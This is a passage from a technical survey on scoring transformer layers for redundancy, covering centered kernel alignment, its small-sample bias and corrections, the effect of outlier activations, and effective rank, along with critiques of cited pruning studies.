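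$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

The term $(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$ is 1 if two directions order and space the tokens identically, and 0 if their coordinates are uncorrelated. Its weight is the product of the two variances, so high-variance directions dominate the sum.

Suppose each layer has one direction with variance 100 and 99 directions with variance 1, so the large direction holds about half of the total variance. If the two layers share only the large direction, CKA is 10,000/10,099, or 0.99. If they share only the 99 small directions, CKA is 99/10,099, or 0.01, although the layers again share about half of their variance.

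CKA approaches $(u_1\cdot v_1)^2$ as the first direction's share of the variance approaches 1. In that limit, it compares only one coordinate per token, however wide the model is.

### Scores for single layers

CKA needs two layers, so ranking layers with it takes a further step. The score closest in spirit to block influence is one minus the CKA of a layer's input and output:

$$s_l = 1 - \mathrm{CKA}(H_l, H_{l+1})$$

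where $H_l$ is the matrix of hidden states entering layer $l$. This score tends to fall with depth in pre-norm models for the same reason as BI. Suppose that the updates are random vectors, independent of the incoming states and spread over directions in the same proportions, with relative length $r$. With many tokens, CKA is then $1/(1+r^2)$, which is the square of the cosine between a token's input and output. If every layer adds a vector as long as the original embedding, the score is 0.50 for the first layer, 0.09 for the tenth and 0.03 for the thirtieth. Dividing by the lengths of $K$ and $L$ does not prevent this, because it removes only the overall scale of each layer's states.

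Small differences between neighbouring layers can also add up, so high CKA between each adjacent pair does not show that the stack as a whole does little. A CKA of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees between the two similarity matrices. Ten such steps in the same direction total about 81 degrees, which gives a CKA of about 0.15 between the first and last states.

The other common score is a layer's average similarity to all the other layers:

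$$a_l = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{m\neq l}\mathrm{CKA}(H_{l+1}, H_{m+1})$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and the states are now layer outputs. A high value may look like a sign of redundancy, but it depends heavily on how many similar layers there are. In a 30-layer model made of one group of 20 layers and one of 10, with a CKA of 1 inside each group and 0.2 between them, every layer in the large group scores 0.72 and every layer in the small group 0.45. Nothing about the layers' own updates enters into this. Since a hidden state accumulates all earlier updates, its similarity to other states says little about the latest one.

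Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, tested a related rule. They divided a language model's layers into groups of similar layers, kept one layer from each group and briefly trained adapters to recover lost performance. Keeping the layer with the highest average similarity to the rest of its group worked worse than keeping the layer with the highest BI. It gave a perplexity of 449.88 rather than 35.25 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 35.01 rather than 26.65 in Qwen2.5-7B. They reason that the other layers in a group can best compensate for losing its most typical layer.

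### Reading the heatmap

Researchers usually show CKA for all pairs of layers as a heatmap, with the layers in order along both axes. The diagonal is always 1 because each layer matches itself, and the heatmap is symmetric about it. A bright square on the diagonal marks consecutive layers that arrange the tokens alike. A dark row and column mark a layer unlike the rest. A bright patch away from the diagonal means that two distant groups of layers resemble each other more than they resemble the layers in between. The colour scale is worth checking first, since a scale from 0.9 to 1 makes small differences look like sharp boundaries.

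The pattern also depends on where in the network the activations come from. Kornblith and colleagues found a checkerboard in residual image networks, as did Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* States recorded after a residual addition resembled one another but not activations recorded inside a block. A transformer heatmap that mixed hidden states with sublayer outputs could show a similar pattern for the same reason.

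Bright squares in the heatmap sometimes mark layers that add little. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of an image network eight times, which made it less accurate, and found that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which agrees with the heatmap.

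#### Groups of layers in language models

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, drew CKA heatmaps for LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Bright squares in the middle of each heatmap showed groups of similar layers, while the first two layers and the last one differed from the rest. They therefore kept those three layers unchanged and merged runs of the others, adding the differences between neighbouring layers' weights to the weights of one base layer. CKA motivated the method, but the procedure chooses which layers to merge by cosine similarity between the final hidden states of the merged and original models, extending a run for as long as the similarity stays above a threshold.

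With 35% of Vicuna-7B pruned and the model briefly retrained, the merged model averaged 56.3% on seven multiple-choice tests, compared with 54.6% for the best competing method. On LLaMA2-7B at the same pruning level, it scored 51.9%, compared with 52.4% for the best competitor. These scores are at most indirect evidence about CKA, because the merging decisions are based on cosine similarity.

Usama and Jung computed full CKA matrices for thirteen language models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states over each of 512 short texts, so each row of a layer's hidden-state matrix represents a text instead of a token. They then counted the pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8. Among these, there were 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones. They conclude that redundancy in these models is not confined to neighbouring layers.

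The ratio overstates the case, because a model has far more non-adjacent pairs to begin with. Dividing by the number of possible pairs gives a clearer comparison:

| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs at 0.8 or above | Non-adjacent pairs at 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 (100%) | 555 of 595 (93%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 (100%) | 376 of 465 (81%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 (96%) | 125 of 351 (36%) |
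| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 114 of 595 (19%) |

Adjacent layers are more similar than non-adjacent ones in every row. In SmolLM3-3B, nearly every pair passes the threshold, so the threshold hardly separates any layers, whereas only a minority of pairs pass in Qwen3-4B.

Their compression method treats the layers as points in a network linked by similarity, and uses a clustering algorithm to find groups of layers that need not be consecutive. In Qwen2.5-7B, one group combined the first three layers with the last three. With CKA as the similarity and half of the layers removed, perplexity after repair was 48.92 with these groups, 82.93 when the layers in each group had to be consecutive, and 99.63 when the model was cut into equal runs of consecutive layers. So the off-diagonal part of the heatmap contained useful information in this model.

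### CKA and cosine similarity across layers

All layers of a transformer have the same width, so we can also compare two distant layers token by token. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) subtracts the mean state at each of two depths, takes the cosine between each sample's two centred states, and averages over samples. Without the mean subtraction, the result for adjacent layers would be close to one minus BI.

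*Tracing Representation Progression* trained a small vision transformer on two sets of images and compared every layer with the last. The curves for CKA and average cosine followed each other closely. Rotating all of a layer's vectors in the same way would lower the cosine without affecting CKA, so the paper concludes that there is little rotation between layers. It attributes this to residual connections. Without them, nothing in a network encourages layers to use the same coordinates for the same features.

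In the random-update example, CKA is the squared cosine, so the two measures would rank pairs of layers identically. But real updates are not random, and similar curves in a vision transformer don't guarantee that the measures are interchangeable in a language model. When Usama and Jung grouped the layers of Qwen2.5-7B by cosine similarity, perplexity after repair was 35.01, compared with 48.92 for CKA. They made cosine the default and used CKA only when cosine gave very uneven groups, as it did for four of the thirteen models.

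The results also depended on whether the rows compared by CKA were individual tokens or text averages. Mistral-7B was the only model on which their method, using text averages, did clearly worse than *ShortGPT*'s BI ranking, with a perplexity of 32.16 against 28.36. Using individual tokens lowered the perplexity to 29.86. In this model, 5% of the positions in the text held 68.4% of the variance across positions, compared with 14–16% in models with standard attention. They attribute this to Mistral's attention, which looks back over a limited window, but a few tokens with very large states would also produce it.

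### Bias from small samples

With few samples and many coordinates, the standard formula gives high scores even to unrelated data. The cause is the diagonal of the similarity matrices, where each token meets itself. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ contain independent random numbers with variance 1, in $n$ rows and $p$ columns. The dot product of a token with itself is about $p$, in both matrices. The dot product of two different tokens is a random number of typical size $\sqrt p$, and its sign in $K$ has nothing to do with its sign in $L$. The diagonal therefore contributes about $np^2$ to the numerator, and the rest cancels out. Each factor of the denominator, before taking the root, is about $np^2+n^2p$, so

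$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p} = \frac{p}{n+p}$$

For a width of 4,096, this gives the following scores for data with no relationship at all.

| Number of samples | Standard CKA of unrelated data |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a more general version for matrices of different widths. When the widths are equal, the two versions give practically the same value.

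The standard estimate is also too high for related layers. In the random-update example, it works out as a weighted average of 1 and the true value, with weight $p$ on 1 and weight $n$ on the true value. If a layer's true CKA with its input is 0.80, the estimate from 256 tokens at width 4,096 is 0.988. Differences between layers shrink to a seventeenth of their true size, so a heatmap of these estimates would be bright nearly everywhere.

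Real hidden states don't spread their variance evenly over all coordinates, which makes the bias smaller. For Gaussian data, $p$ in the formula is replaced by roughly $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, the number of equally strong directions that would produce the same bias. If that number is 50, the score for unrelated data with 512 samples is only 0.09. But the number, and therefore the bias, can differ between layers, which can change their ranking as well as their scores.

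In the thirteen-model comparison, Usama and Jung used the standard formula with 512 texts, and Qwen2.5-7B has a width of 3,584. At that sample size and width, unrelated data with evenly spread variance would score 0.875, above their similarity threshold of 0.8. Their actual baseline is probably much lower, but without a corrected estimate one can't tell how many pairs pass the threshold because of the sample size. They report that their results are stable down to 64 texts, which is reassuring about noise but doesn't rule out bias.

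#### The debiased estimator

The remedy is to leave out the comparisons of tokens with themselves. Write $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the uncentred similarity matrices $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ with zeros on the diagonal, and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones. The corrected numerator is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left(\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1\;\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right)$$

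CKA is built on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). The first term multiplies matching off-diagonal entries and sums the products, and the other two terms do the centring. Debiased CKA then divides $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)$ by the square root of $\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,K)\times\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L,L)$. The result stays near zero for unrelated data and can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 samples and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Standard CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They also compared image networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same images. Standard CKA was high, but it hardly changed when they shuffled which recording went with which image. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled data. For the matched data, it was slightly positive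 with brain scans (fMRI) but showed no alignment with magnetic recordings (MEG).

The correction also makes small batches usable. Nguyen and colleagues compute the three HSIC terms on batches of 256 samples, average each term over the batches, and then form the ratio. The result does not depend on the batch size. Computing CKA on each batch and averaging the scores is less accurate. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives errors of 0.01 to 0.1 with batches of 100, which are large compared with typical differences between neighbouring layers.

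Debiasing removes most of the systematic error but not the random variation from one sample to the next. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) repeatedly sampled subsets of images and found that linear CKA between vision models was stable with 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel still varied slightly more, even with 30,000. These figures are only a rough guide for language models, because neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so a set of tokens carries less independent information than the same number of images.

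#### Calibration by shuffling

Another approach measures the chance level instead of deriving it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shuffles the rows of one matrix many times, so that each token is paired with the wrong one, and recomputes the score each time. It sets a threshold at a high quantile of these scores, such as the 95th percentile. Scores below the threshold become zero, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect match still scores 1. With a threshold of 0.90, a linear rescaling would turn a raw score of 0.95 into 0.5. This works for any similarity measure, including those with no known debiased formula.

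Shuffling can also correct for searching over many pairs of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues take the maximum over all pairs in each shuffle and compare the observed maximum with these shuffled maxima. After this calibration, earlier evidence that vision and language models grow more alike with size largely disappeared for CKA and similar measures, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

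Two layers of one model can easily score above the shuffled baseline, because the residual stream carries the earlier state into the later one and so guarantees some relationship between them. The calibrated value may still be useful because it removes the part of the score that comes from width and sample size.

#### Why some bias always remains

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA is unbiased in every case. Their setting comes from neuroscience, where experiments sample both neurons and inputs.

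The proof needs only a simple family of examples. In one system, all neurons respond to the input according to the same curve. In the other, each neuron follows that curve with probability $q$ and an unrelated curve otherwise. The true CKA is

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{2q^2-2q+1}}$$

When an experiment samples a fixed number of neurons, the only information it gives about $q$ is how many of them follow the first curve. The average result of any estimator is then a polynomial in $q$. The expression above is not a polynomial, so no estimator's average can equal it over any range of $q$.

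This proof does not apply directly to language models, because an analyst can record every coordinate of the hidden state. But debiased CKA is still a ratio of estimates, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased, so "debiased" describes it better than "unbiased".

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues study a related quantity that avoids the ratio, the centred kernel distance. Its square is

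$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)+\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$$

with each kernel divided by the number of neurons. This does have an unbiased estimator, and its error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. They make no claim that the distance is preferable in general. For the residual stream it has an obvious drawback, which is that it depends on scale. Hidden states grow with depth in pre-norm models, so two layers with identical arrangements could be far apart simply because one has longer vectors.

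### Dominant data points

The second fault of CKA is that a few data points with very large activations can create a direction that dominates the score, because CKA weights directions by their variance. Using more samples does not fix this. The problem came to light in image networks, when Nguyen and colleagues trained residual networks of increasing width and depth. They found that the larger networks developed a large bright square in the heatmap, mostly in the later layers, which they named the block structure. It also appeared in smaller networks when they reduced the amount of training data.

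Inside the block, one principal direction explained most of the variance, and it was nearly the same in every layer. Removing that direction from the activations made the block almost vanish from the heatmap. Deleting some of the layers inside the block reduced accuracy only slightly, so in these networks the bright square did coincide with redundant layers. But the high CKA reflected that one shared direction, and the layers were much less alike in the rest of the representation.

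Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced that direction to a small number of images whose coordinates along it were orders of magnitude above the median. Within each network, these images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in an otherwise identical network with different starting weights. Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the first network, and plain white images did so in the second.

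They then left the dominant images out of the CKA calculation, without changing the networks. Dropping the top 10% removed the block in all three training runs they examined, and in one run the top 1% was enough. Blocks were weaker with RBF and cosine kernels, but they also depended on the dominant images. Training with randomly altered colours reduced the block, and a penalty on the first principal direction could eliminate it without harming accuracy on new images.

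Massive activations, which are confined to a few tokens, may be a counterpart in language models. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 tokens have states of length 1 in unrelated random directions at two depths, and one token has a state of length 100 at both. In each similarity matrix, the large token's entry with itself is about 10,000, and every other token's is about 1. CKA is above 0.99, although the two layers have nothing in common except which token is large. Leaving out the diagonal does not fully solve this, because subtracting the mean also gives the large token a distinctive relationship to every other token.

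A few points can lower the score just as easily if they are extreme in only one of the two layers. According to Murphy and colleagues, a series of papers by Davari and colleagues showed that moving a subset of the points can raise or lower CKA almost at will without changing what the network does. Soares and colleagues compared a set of points with a copy in which they had moved 2% of the points in random directions. As they moved those points farther, CKA fell to nearly zero, although the other 98% were identical. The same happened with 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer. They also described the reverse failure, in which shuffling points within one of two distant clusters leaves CKA close to 1 because the gap between the clusters accounts for nearly all of the variance.

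#### Ways to reduce their influence

The simplest precaution, based on the 2022 experiment, is to recompute CKA without the samples that have the largest activations and check whether the heatmap changes much. Pandhare and Dhoka did something similar for block influence by leaving out the special first token. It also helps to report the share of variance along the first principal direction at each depth, because if that share is close to 1, the heatmap mostly compares that one direction.

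Soares and colleagues propose a different measure that uses only the order of distances. For three points picked at random, each layer determines whether the first is closer to the second or to the third. Their triplet index is the share of triplets for which both layers give the same answer. Unrelated data score about 0.5 regardless of width or sample size, so the index needs no baseline correction. An outlier can affect only the triplets that contain it, which is 0.3% of them for one extreme token among 1,000. Moving 2% of the points can lower a perfect score to about 0.94 at worst. About 18,500 random triplets are enough to estimate the index to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the data set.

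Measures that compare near neighbours can be sensitive to a small fraction of the points. In the test with 2% of the points moved, two neighbourhood measures based on dot products also dropped to nearly zero, because a very long vector has a large dot product with many other points and so counts as their near neighbour.

An index that uses only the order of distances misses some real changes. In one of Soares and colleagues' examples, two pairs of points lie far apart, and the gap within one pair shrinks from 2 to 1. The order of distances from each point stays the same, so the triplet index remains at 1. A second index, which compares distances between separate pairs of points, falls to one third. Their main tests use image models and models that match images with text, so we don't yet know how either index would rank the layers of a language model.

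## Effective rank: how many directions a layer's activations use

Effective rank estimates how many directions a matrix uses, counting weak directions less than strong ones. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for signal processing, where engineers often adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Ordinary rank is always a whole number, so standard optimisation methods can't minimise it, and a little noise gives almost any matrix full rank. The effective rank of the hidden states describes a single depth, unlike block influence and CKA, which compare two.

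### Computing the effective rank

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each direction $i$ a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures how strongly the matrix uses that direction.

1. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the results $p_k$ add up to one.
2. Compute the entropy of the $p_k$, which is low when a few values dominate and high when they are similar.
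3. Take the exponential of the entropy.

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their entropy is 1.21, so the effective rank is 3.36.

Effective rank ranges from 1, when the matrix uses a single direction, to the algebraic rank, when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change its effective rank, so the growth of hidden states with depth does not in itself affect the measure. Rotating the matrix doesn't change it either, so two layers can have the same effective rank while using completely different directions.

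### Other ways to count directions

Several other quantities are also called "rank" or "dimensionality". The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The participation ratio is $(\sum_k\sigma_k^2)^2/\sum_k\sigma_k^4$, which also determines the small-sample bias of CKA. Many studies instead report the number of principal directions needed to explain 90% of the variance.

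The table gives the values for three matrices, each with 100 non-zero singular values. The 90% count assumes that the columns have mean zero.

| Singular values | Algebraic rank | Effective rank | Effective rank from squares | Stable rank | Directions for 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 10 of size 10, 90 of size 1 | 100 | 56.6 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 10 |
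| 1 of size 1,000, 99 of size 1 | 100 | 2.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The 90% count can be sensitive to the threshold. In the second row, ten directions explain 91.7% of the variance, but reaching 95% takes 46.

### Squares, centring and sample size

The fourth column of the table uses the squared singular values instead of the singular values. For centred hidden states, the squares are proportional to the variances along the principal directions. Del Giudice's (2020) tutorial, which uses examples from personality psychology, describes effective dimensionality in terms of variance, as the number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the data.

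Squaring gives strong directions even more weight, so it never raises the effective rank. In the second row of the table, it lowers the value from 56.6 to 15.9. The two conventions can also order layers differently, so values from studies that use different conventions are not comparable.

Roy and Vetterli's interpretation of their measure supports squaring the singular values $\sigma_k$ when the matrix holds hidden states. They consider random vectors of width $M$ whose variances along perpendicular directions are $\sigma_k$. Multiplying one component from each of $R$ such vectors, in every combination, gives $M^R$ coefficients. For large $R$, about $\mathrm{erank}^R$ coefficients are enough for an accurate approximation, or $\mathrm{erank}$ per vector. In a matrix of hidden states, however, the variances are proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, so this interpretation applies to the version with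 squares.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) use the squared version in *Layer by Layer* and call it matrix-based entropy. They also state a theorem that Roy and Vetterli's effective rank is never larger than the exponential of this entropy. The inequality should point the other way. In the last row of the table, the effective rank is 2.05 and the exponential of the matrix-based entropy is 1.00. The mistake does not affect their measurements, because they compute the entropy directly.

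Subtracting the mean hidden state first also changes the effective rank. Suppose every token's hidden state is the same vector of length 10 plus a random part of length 1 spread evenly over 100 other directions. After centring, the effective rank is 100. Without centring, it is 20 when computed from the singular values and 1.1 when computed from their squares. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) found an extreme case in untrained 512-layer pre-norm networks. When each layer had only one weight matrix, followed by an activation function that never gives negative values, the layers all pushed the mean in a similar direction. By the last layer, that direction held practically all of the sum of squares, and the effective rank had collapsed. Adding a second weight matrix after the activation function, as in a transformer's feed-forward sublayer, prevented the collapse by making each layer push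 the mean in a different direction.

The effective rank also can't exceed the number of tokens, so 200 tokens give at most 200, however wide the model is. Even with many more tokens, a limited sample makes the directions look more unequal than they are. If hidden states of width 4,096 varied equally in every direction, the participation ratio would be about 804 with 1,000 tokens and 3,935 with 100,000. A comparison between layers should therefore use the same tokens at every depth.

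### Hidden states, updates, weights and Jacobians

Researchers apply effective rank to at least four kinds of matrix, and each answers a different question about the layer.

| Matrix | What its effective rank describes |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | How many directions the tokens occupy at one depth |
| Update | How many directions the layer writes to on a given text |
| Weights | How many directions a weight matrix can pass on, whatever the text |
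| Jacobian | How many directions of a small change in the input survive in the output |

The rank of a layer's update is the most direct description of what the layer adds, but published figures for it are rare. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) gives one indirectly. Salfati replaced the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map that could write to only 773 of the model's 4,096 directions, enough to cover 95% of the variance of the layer's update on the calibration text. This raised perplexity by 1.71. The same method failed when applied to several layers at once. Five replacements raised perplexity by 151, partly because each one changed the inputs of the layers after it.

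A weight matrix can have a high effective rank even if the layer's activations use few directions, because the inputs to the matrix may cover only a few. Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured the effective rank of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. To compare models of different sizes, they divided each rank by the width of the sublayer's intermediate representation. Larger models used a slightly larger share of the available directions. In the smaller models, the share tended to fall in later layers as training went on.

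They also checked whether layers with high-rank weights were the ones whose outputs settled early in training. For attention sublayers, the correlation between these two yes-or-no labels was 1.00 in the smallest model and 0.73 in the largest. For feed-forward sublayers, it was 0.63 in the smallest and 0.11 in the largest. The smallest model has only six layers, so its correlation of 1.00 is based on very few cases. The result also concerns how fast a layer learns, which may not match how much the finished model relies on it.

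The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs, so its rank depends on the function. Everett distinguishes the Jacobian of the whole network from that of a single feed-forward sublayer without its residual connection. In an untrained network, the ReLU activation function sets about half of the sublayer's intermediate values to zero, which removes directions. If the sublayer first expands the vector to at least twice its width, enough directions survive to keep the sublayer's Jacobian at full rank. Transformers typically expand it about four times. The Jacobian of the whole network can still lose effective rank as more layers' Jacobians are multiplied together.

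### What a layer adds to the rank

The hidden states after a layer are the sum of the embeddings and all the updates so far, so their effective rank describes that sum rather than the layer's own update. If the hidden states entering a layer have an effective rank of 500 and the layer adds nothing, the states leaving it also have an effective rank of 500. Scoring layers by this number would rate that layer as highly as the one before it.

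The change in effective rank from a layer's input to its output is closer to a measure of the layer's contribution, since a layer that changes nothing scores zero. But it does not measure how much the layer changes the hidden states. A layer can replace old directions with the same number of new ones and leave the effective rank unchanged. It can also lower the effective rank without removing anything. For example, if the incoming hidden states have 100 singular values of 1 and the layer adds one new direction with a singular value of 1,000, the algebraic rank rises from 100 to 101, but the effective rank falls from 100 to 2.06.

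If the next layer cancels that strong direction, the effective rank returns to 100. The rank rises by about 98 even though this layer wrote to only one direction. Massive activations can produce the same kind of fall and recovery in real models.

The example also shows that we can't divide the effective rank of a hidden state among the updates that formed it. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank of a sum is at most the sum of the effective ranks when both matrices are positive semidefinite, as covariance matrices are. They left the general case open. In the example, matrices with effective ranks of 2.06 and 1 add up to a matrix with an effective rank of 100, so the rule does not hold for hidden states and updates.

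Reporting both the rank of a layer's update and the change in the rank of the hidden states helps readers distinguish a layer that writes to many directions from one that strengthens or cancels a single direction.

### How the rank changes with depth

The best-known depth profiles come from Skean and colleagues, who ran three kinds of language model on Wikipedia text. They computed the entropy of each passage's token states at every layer and did not take its exponential.

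| Model | Type | Entropy across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Transformer that predicts the next token | Marked dip in the middle |
| BERT-base | Transformer that fills in missing tokens and sees the text on both sides | High throughout |
| Mamba-370M | State-space model, which processes text recurrently without attention | Flatter than Pythia |

The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models (the largest tested had 1 billion parameters). It also deepened during training, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase.

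Skean and colleagues think next-token prediction causes the dip by pushing the middle layers to discard detail. BERT also differs from Pythia in being post-norm, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the training objective. Vision models provide some further support, since AIM, which predicts the next image patch, had a similar dip, while four vision models with other objectives changed more steadily with depth.

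Skean and colleagues also measured entropy inside the layers of Pythia. The outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers showed only mild compression, but entropy dropped sharply once the model added them to the residual stream. Hidden states can therefore have low rank even when the updates use many directions. They suggest that the residual connections filter out noise, but a few strong directions building up in the stream would have the same effect on entropy.

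The profile also depends on the text. When Skean and colleagues replaced more and more tokens with repeats of other tokens in the passage, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. Replacing them with random tokens from the whole vocabulary raised entropy, mainly in the first few layers. Further training can also change the profile. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, kept a higher entropy than the ordinary Qwen 2.5.

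In *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) trained six-layer models of width 64 to fill in missing symbols in artificial sequences, which gave them full control over the data. The sequences used an alphabet of 16 symbols. In some sequences, each symbol was almost independent of those more than a few steps away, while in others the dependence extended much further. Haggi-Mani and Rish computed effective rank from unsquared singular values.

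On the short-range sequences, a model without attention compressed its hidden states to an effective rank of about 1.8. Adding attention did not change the loss, and the final arrangement of the hidden states was similar. On the long-range sequences, attention lowered the loss, and the effective rank rose above 16 in the first layer and then stayed high. So effective rank in the same architecture can either fall across the layers or stay high, depending on what there is to learn from the sequences.

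These models are tiny, and studies of large ones haven't found a single profile. Haggi-Mani and Rish cite two other studies from 2026 that found effective rank falling with depth in large pretrained models, whereas in Pythia it dips and then recovers.

### Whether high rank means importance

A layer with a higher effective rank may not carry more information or matter more. Skean and colleagues used the hidden states of each layer as text embeddings on 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering, and found that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, most of their measures, including entropy, had a strong inverse relationship with performance, so layers with lower entropy tended to produce better embeddings. However, a layer can produce good embeddings without being necessary to the model, and the only way to test whether the model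 needs it is to remove it.

#### Removing high-rank and low-rank attention heads

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, ran a removal test on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. They used two versions of Qwen3-Next, in which most layers replace ordinary attention with linear attention. Instead of looking back at every earlier token, a linear-attention head keeps a summary of them in a matrix of fixed size, here 128 by 128. In the simplest form, each new token adds the product of two vectors, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$:

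$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Each token can raise the algebraic rank of the matrix by at most one, up to the limit of 128. Sun and colleagues define effective rank as the number of singular values that exceed one ten-thousandth of the largest, which is much closer to the algebraic rank than to Roy and Vetterli's measure. For the matrix with one singular value of 1,000 and 99 of 1, their definition gives 100, compared with 2.05 for Roy and Vetterli's.

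The heads fell into two groups. As the model read more text, the rank rose close to the limit in one group and stayed low in the other. The kind of text hardly affected which group a head belonged to, although artificially repetitive input lowered the rank. Sun and colleagues then removed each group in turn and tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on retrieving a fact hidden in a long text.

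| Model | Heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | None | 75.0% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Instruct | High-rank | 68.8% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Instruct | Low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 46.9% |
| Thinking | None | 78.1% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Thinking | High-rank | 65.6% | 90.6% | 62.5% |
| Thinking | Low-rank | 25.0% | 75.0% | 43.8% |

Removing the low-rank heads did more damage in every comparison. Sun and colleagues suggest that high-rank heads store everything until the items interfere with one another, while low-rank heads store only selected information and avoid this interference. They did not test this explanation directly.

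The high-rank heads do contribute, though, since removing them cut the Thinking model's retrieval score from 90.6% to 62.5%. Every score is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions. If so, the Instruct model's fall from 93.8% to 90.6% amounts to one question and the fall to 46.9% to 15. The large effects are hard to explain by chance, but the small ones are weak evidence about how safely one can remove high-rank heads.

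The experiment is good evidence that high rank doesn't imply importance in these heads. It doesn't show that low rank indicates importance in whole layers, because a head's memory matrix is a different object from the hidden states.

#### Keeping only the strongest directions

Salfati tested whether a model can do without the weak directions in its hidden states. In GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, two directions accounted for 90% of the variance after block 3. Salfati restricted the hidden states in blocks 3 to 8 to their strongest directions and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

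| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Discarding about 0.1% of the variance roughly tripled the perplexity, so a low effective rank does not mean the model can do without the remaining directions. The restriction covered six blocks, and accumulated errors may explain part of the increase in perplexity. Salfati also used only 16 text samples for most experiments.

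In Mistral 7B, he compared the 128 highest-variance directions after block 15 with the 128 directions that best predicted the final block's output. The two sets overlapped by 4%. By the usual measure of overlap, two random sets of this size would share about 3%, so variance barely indicated which directions were predictive. However, some of the mismatch comes from the method, because he found the predictive directions by canonical correlation analysis, which largely ignores how much variance a direction has.

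Salfati's explanation is that a direction's importance equals its variance times the model's sensitivity to it. He reports that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was about the same in all 768 directions of GPT-2, and concludes that importance is spread widely. This doesn't follow, because if sensitivity is uniform, importance is as concentrated as variance, and the strongest directions should have been nearly sufficient. The perplexity results don't depend on the formula, but they still lack an explanation.

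#### Counting only directions that affect the output

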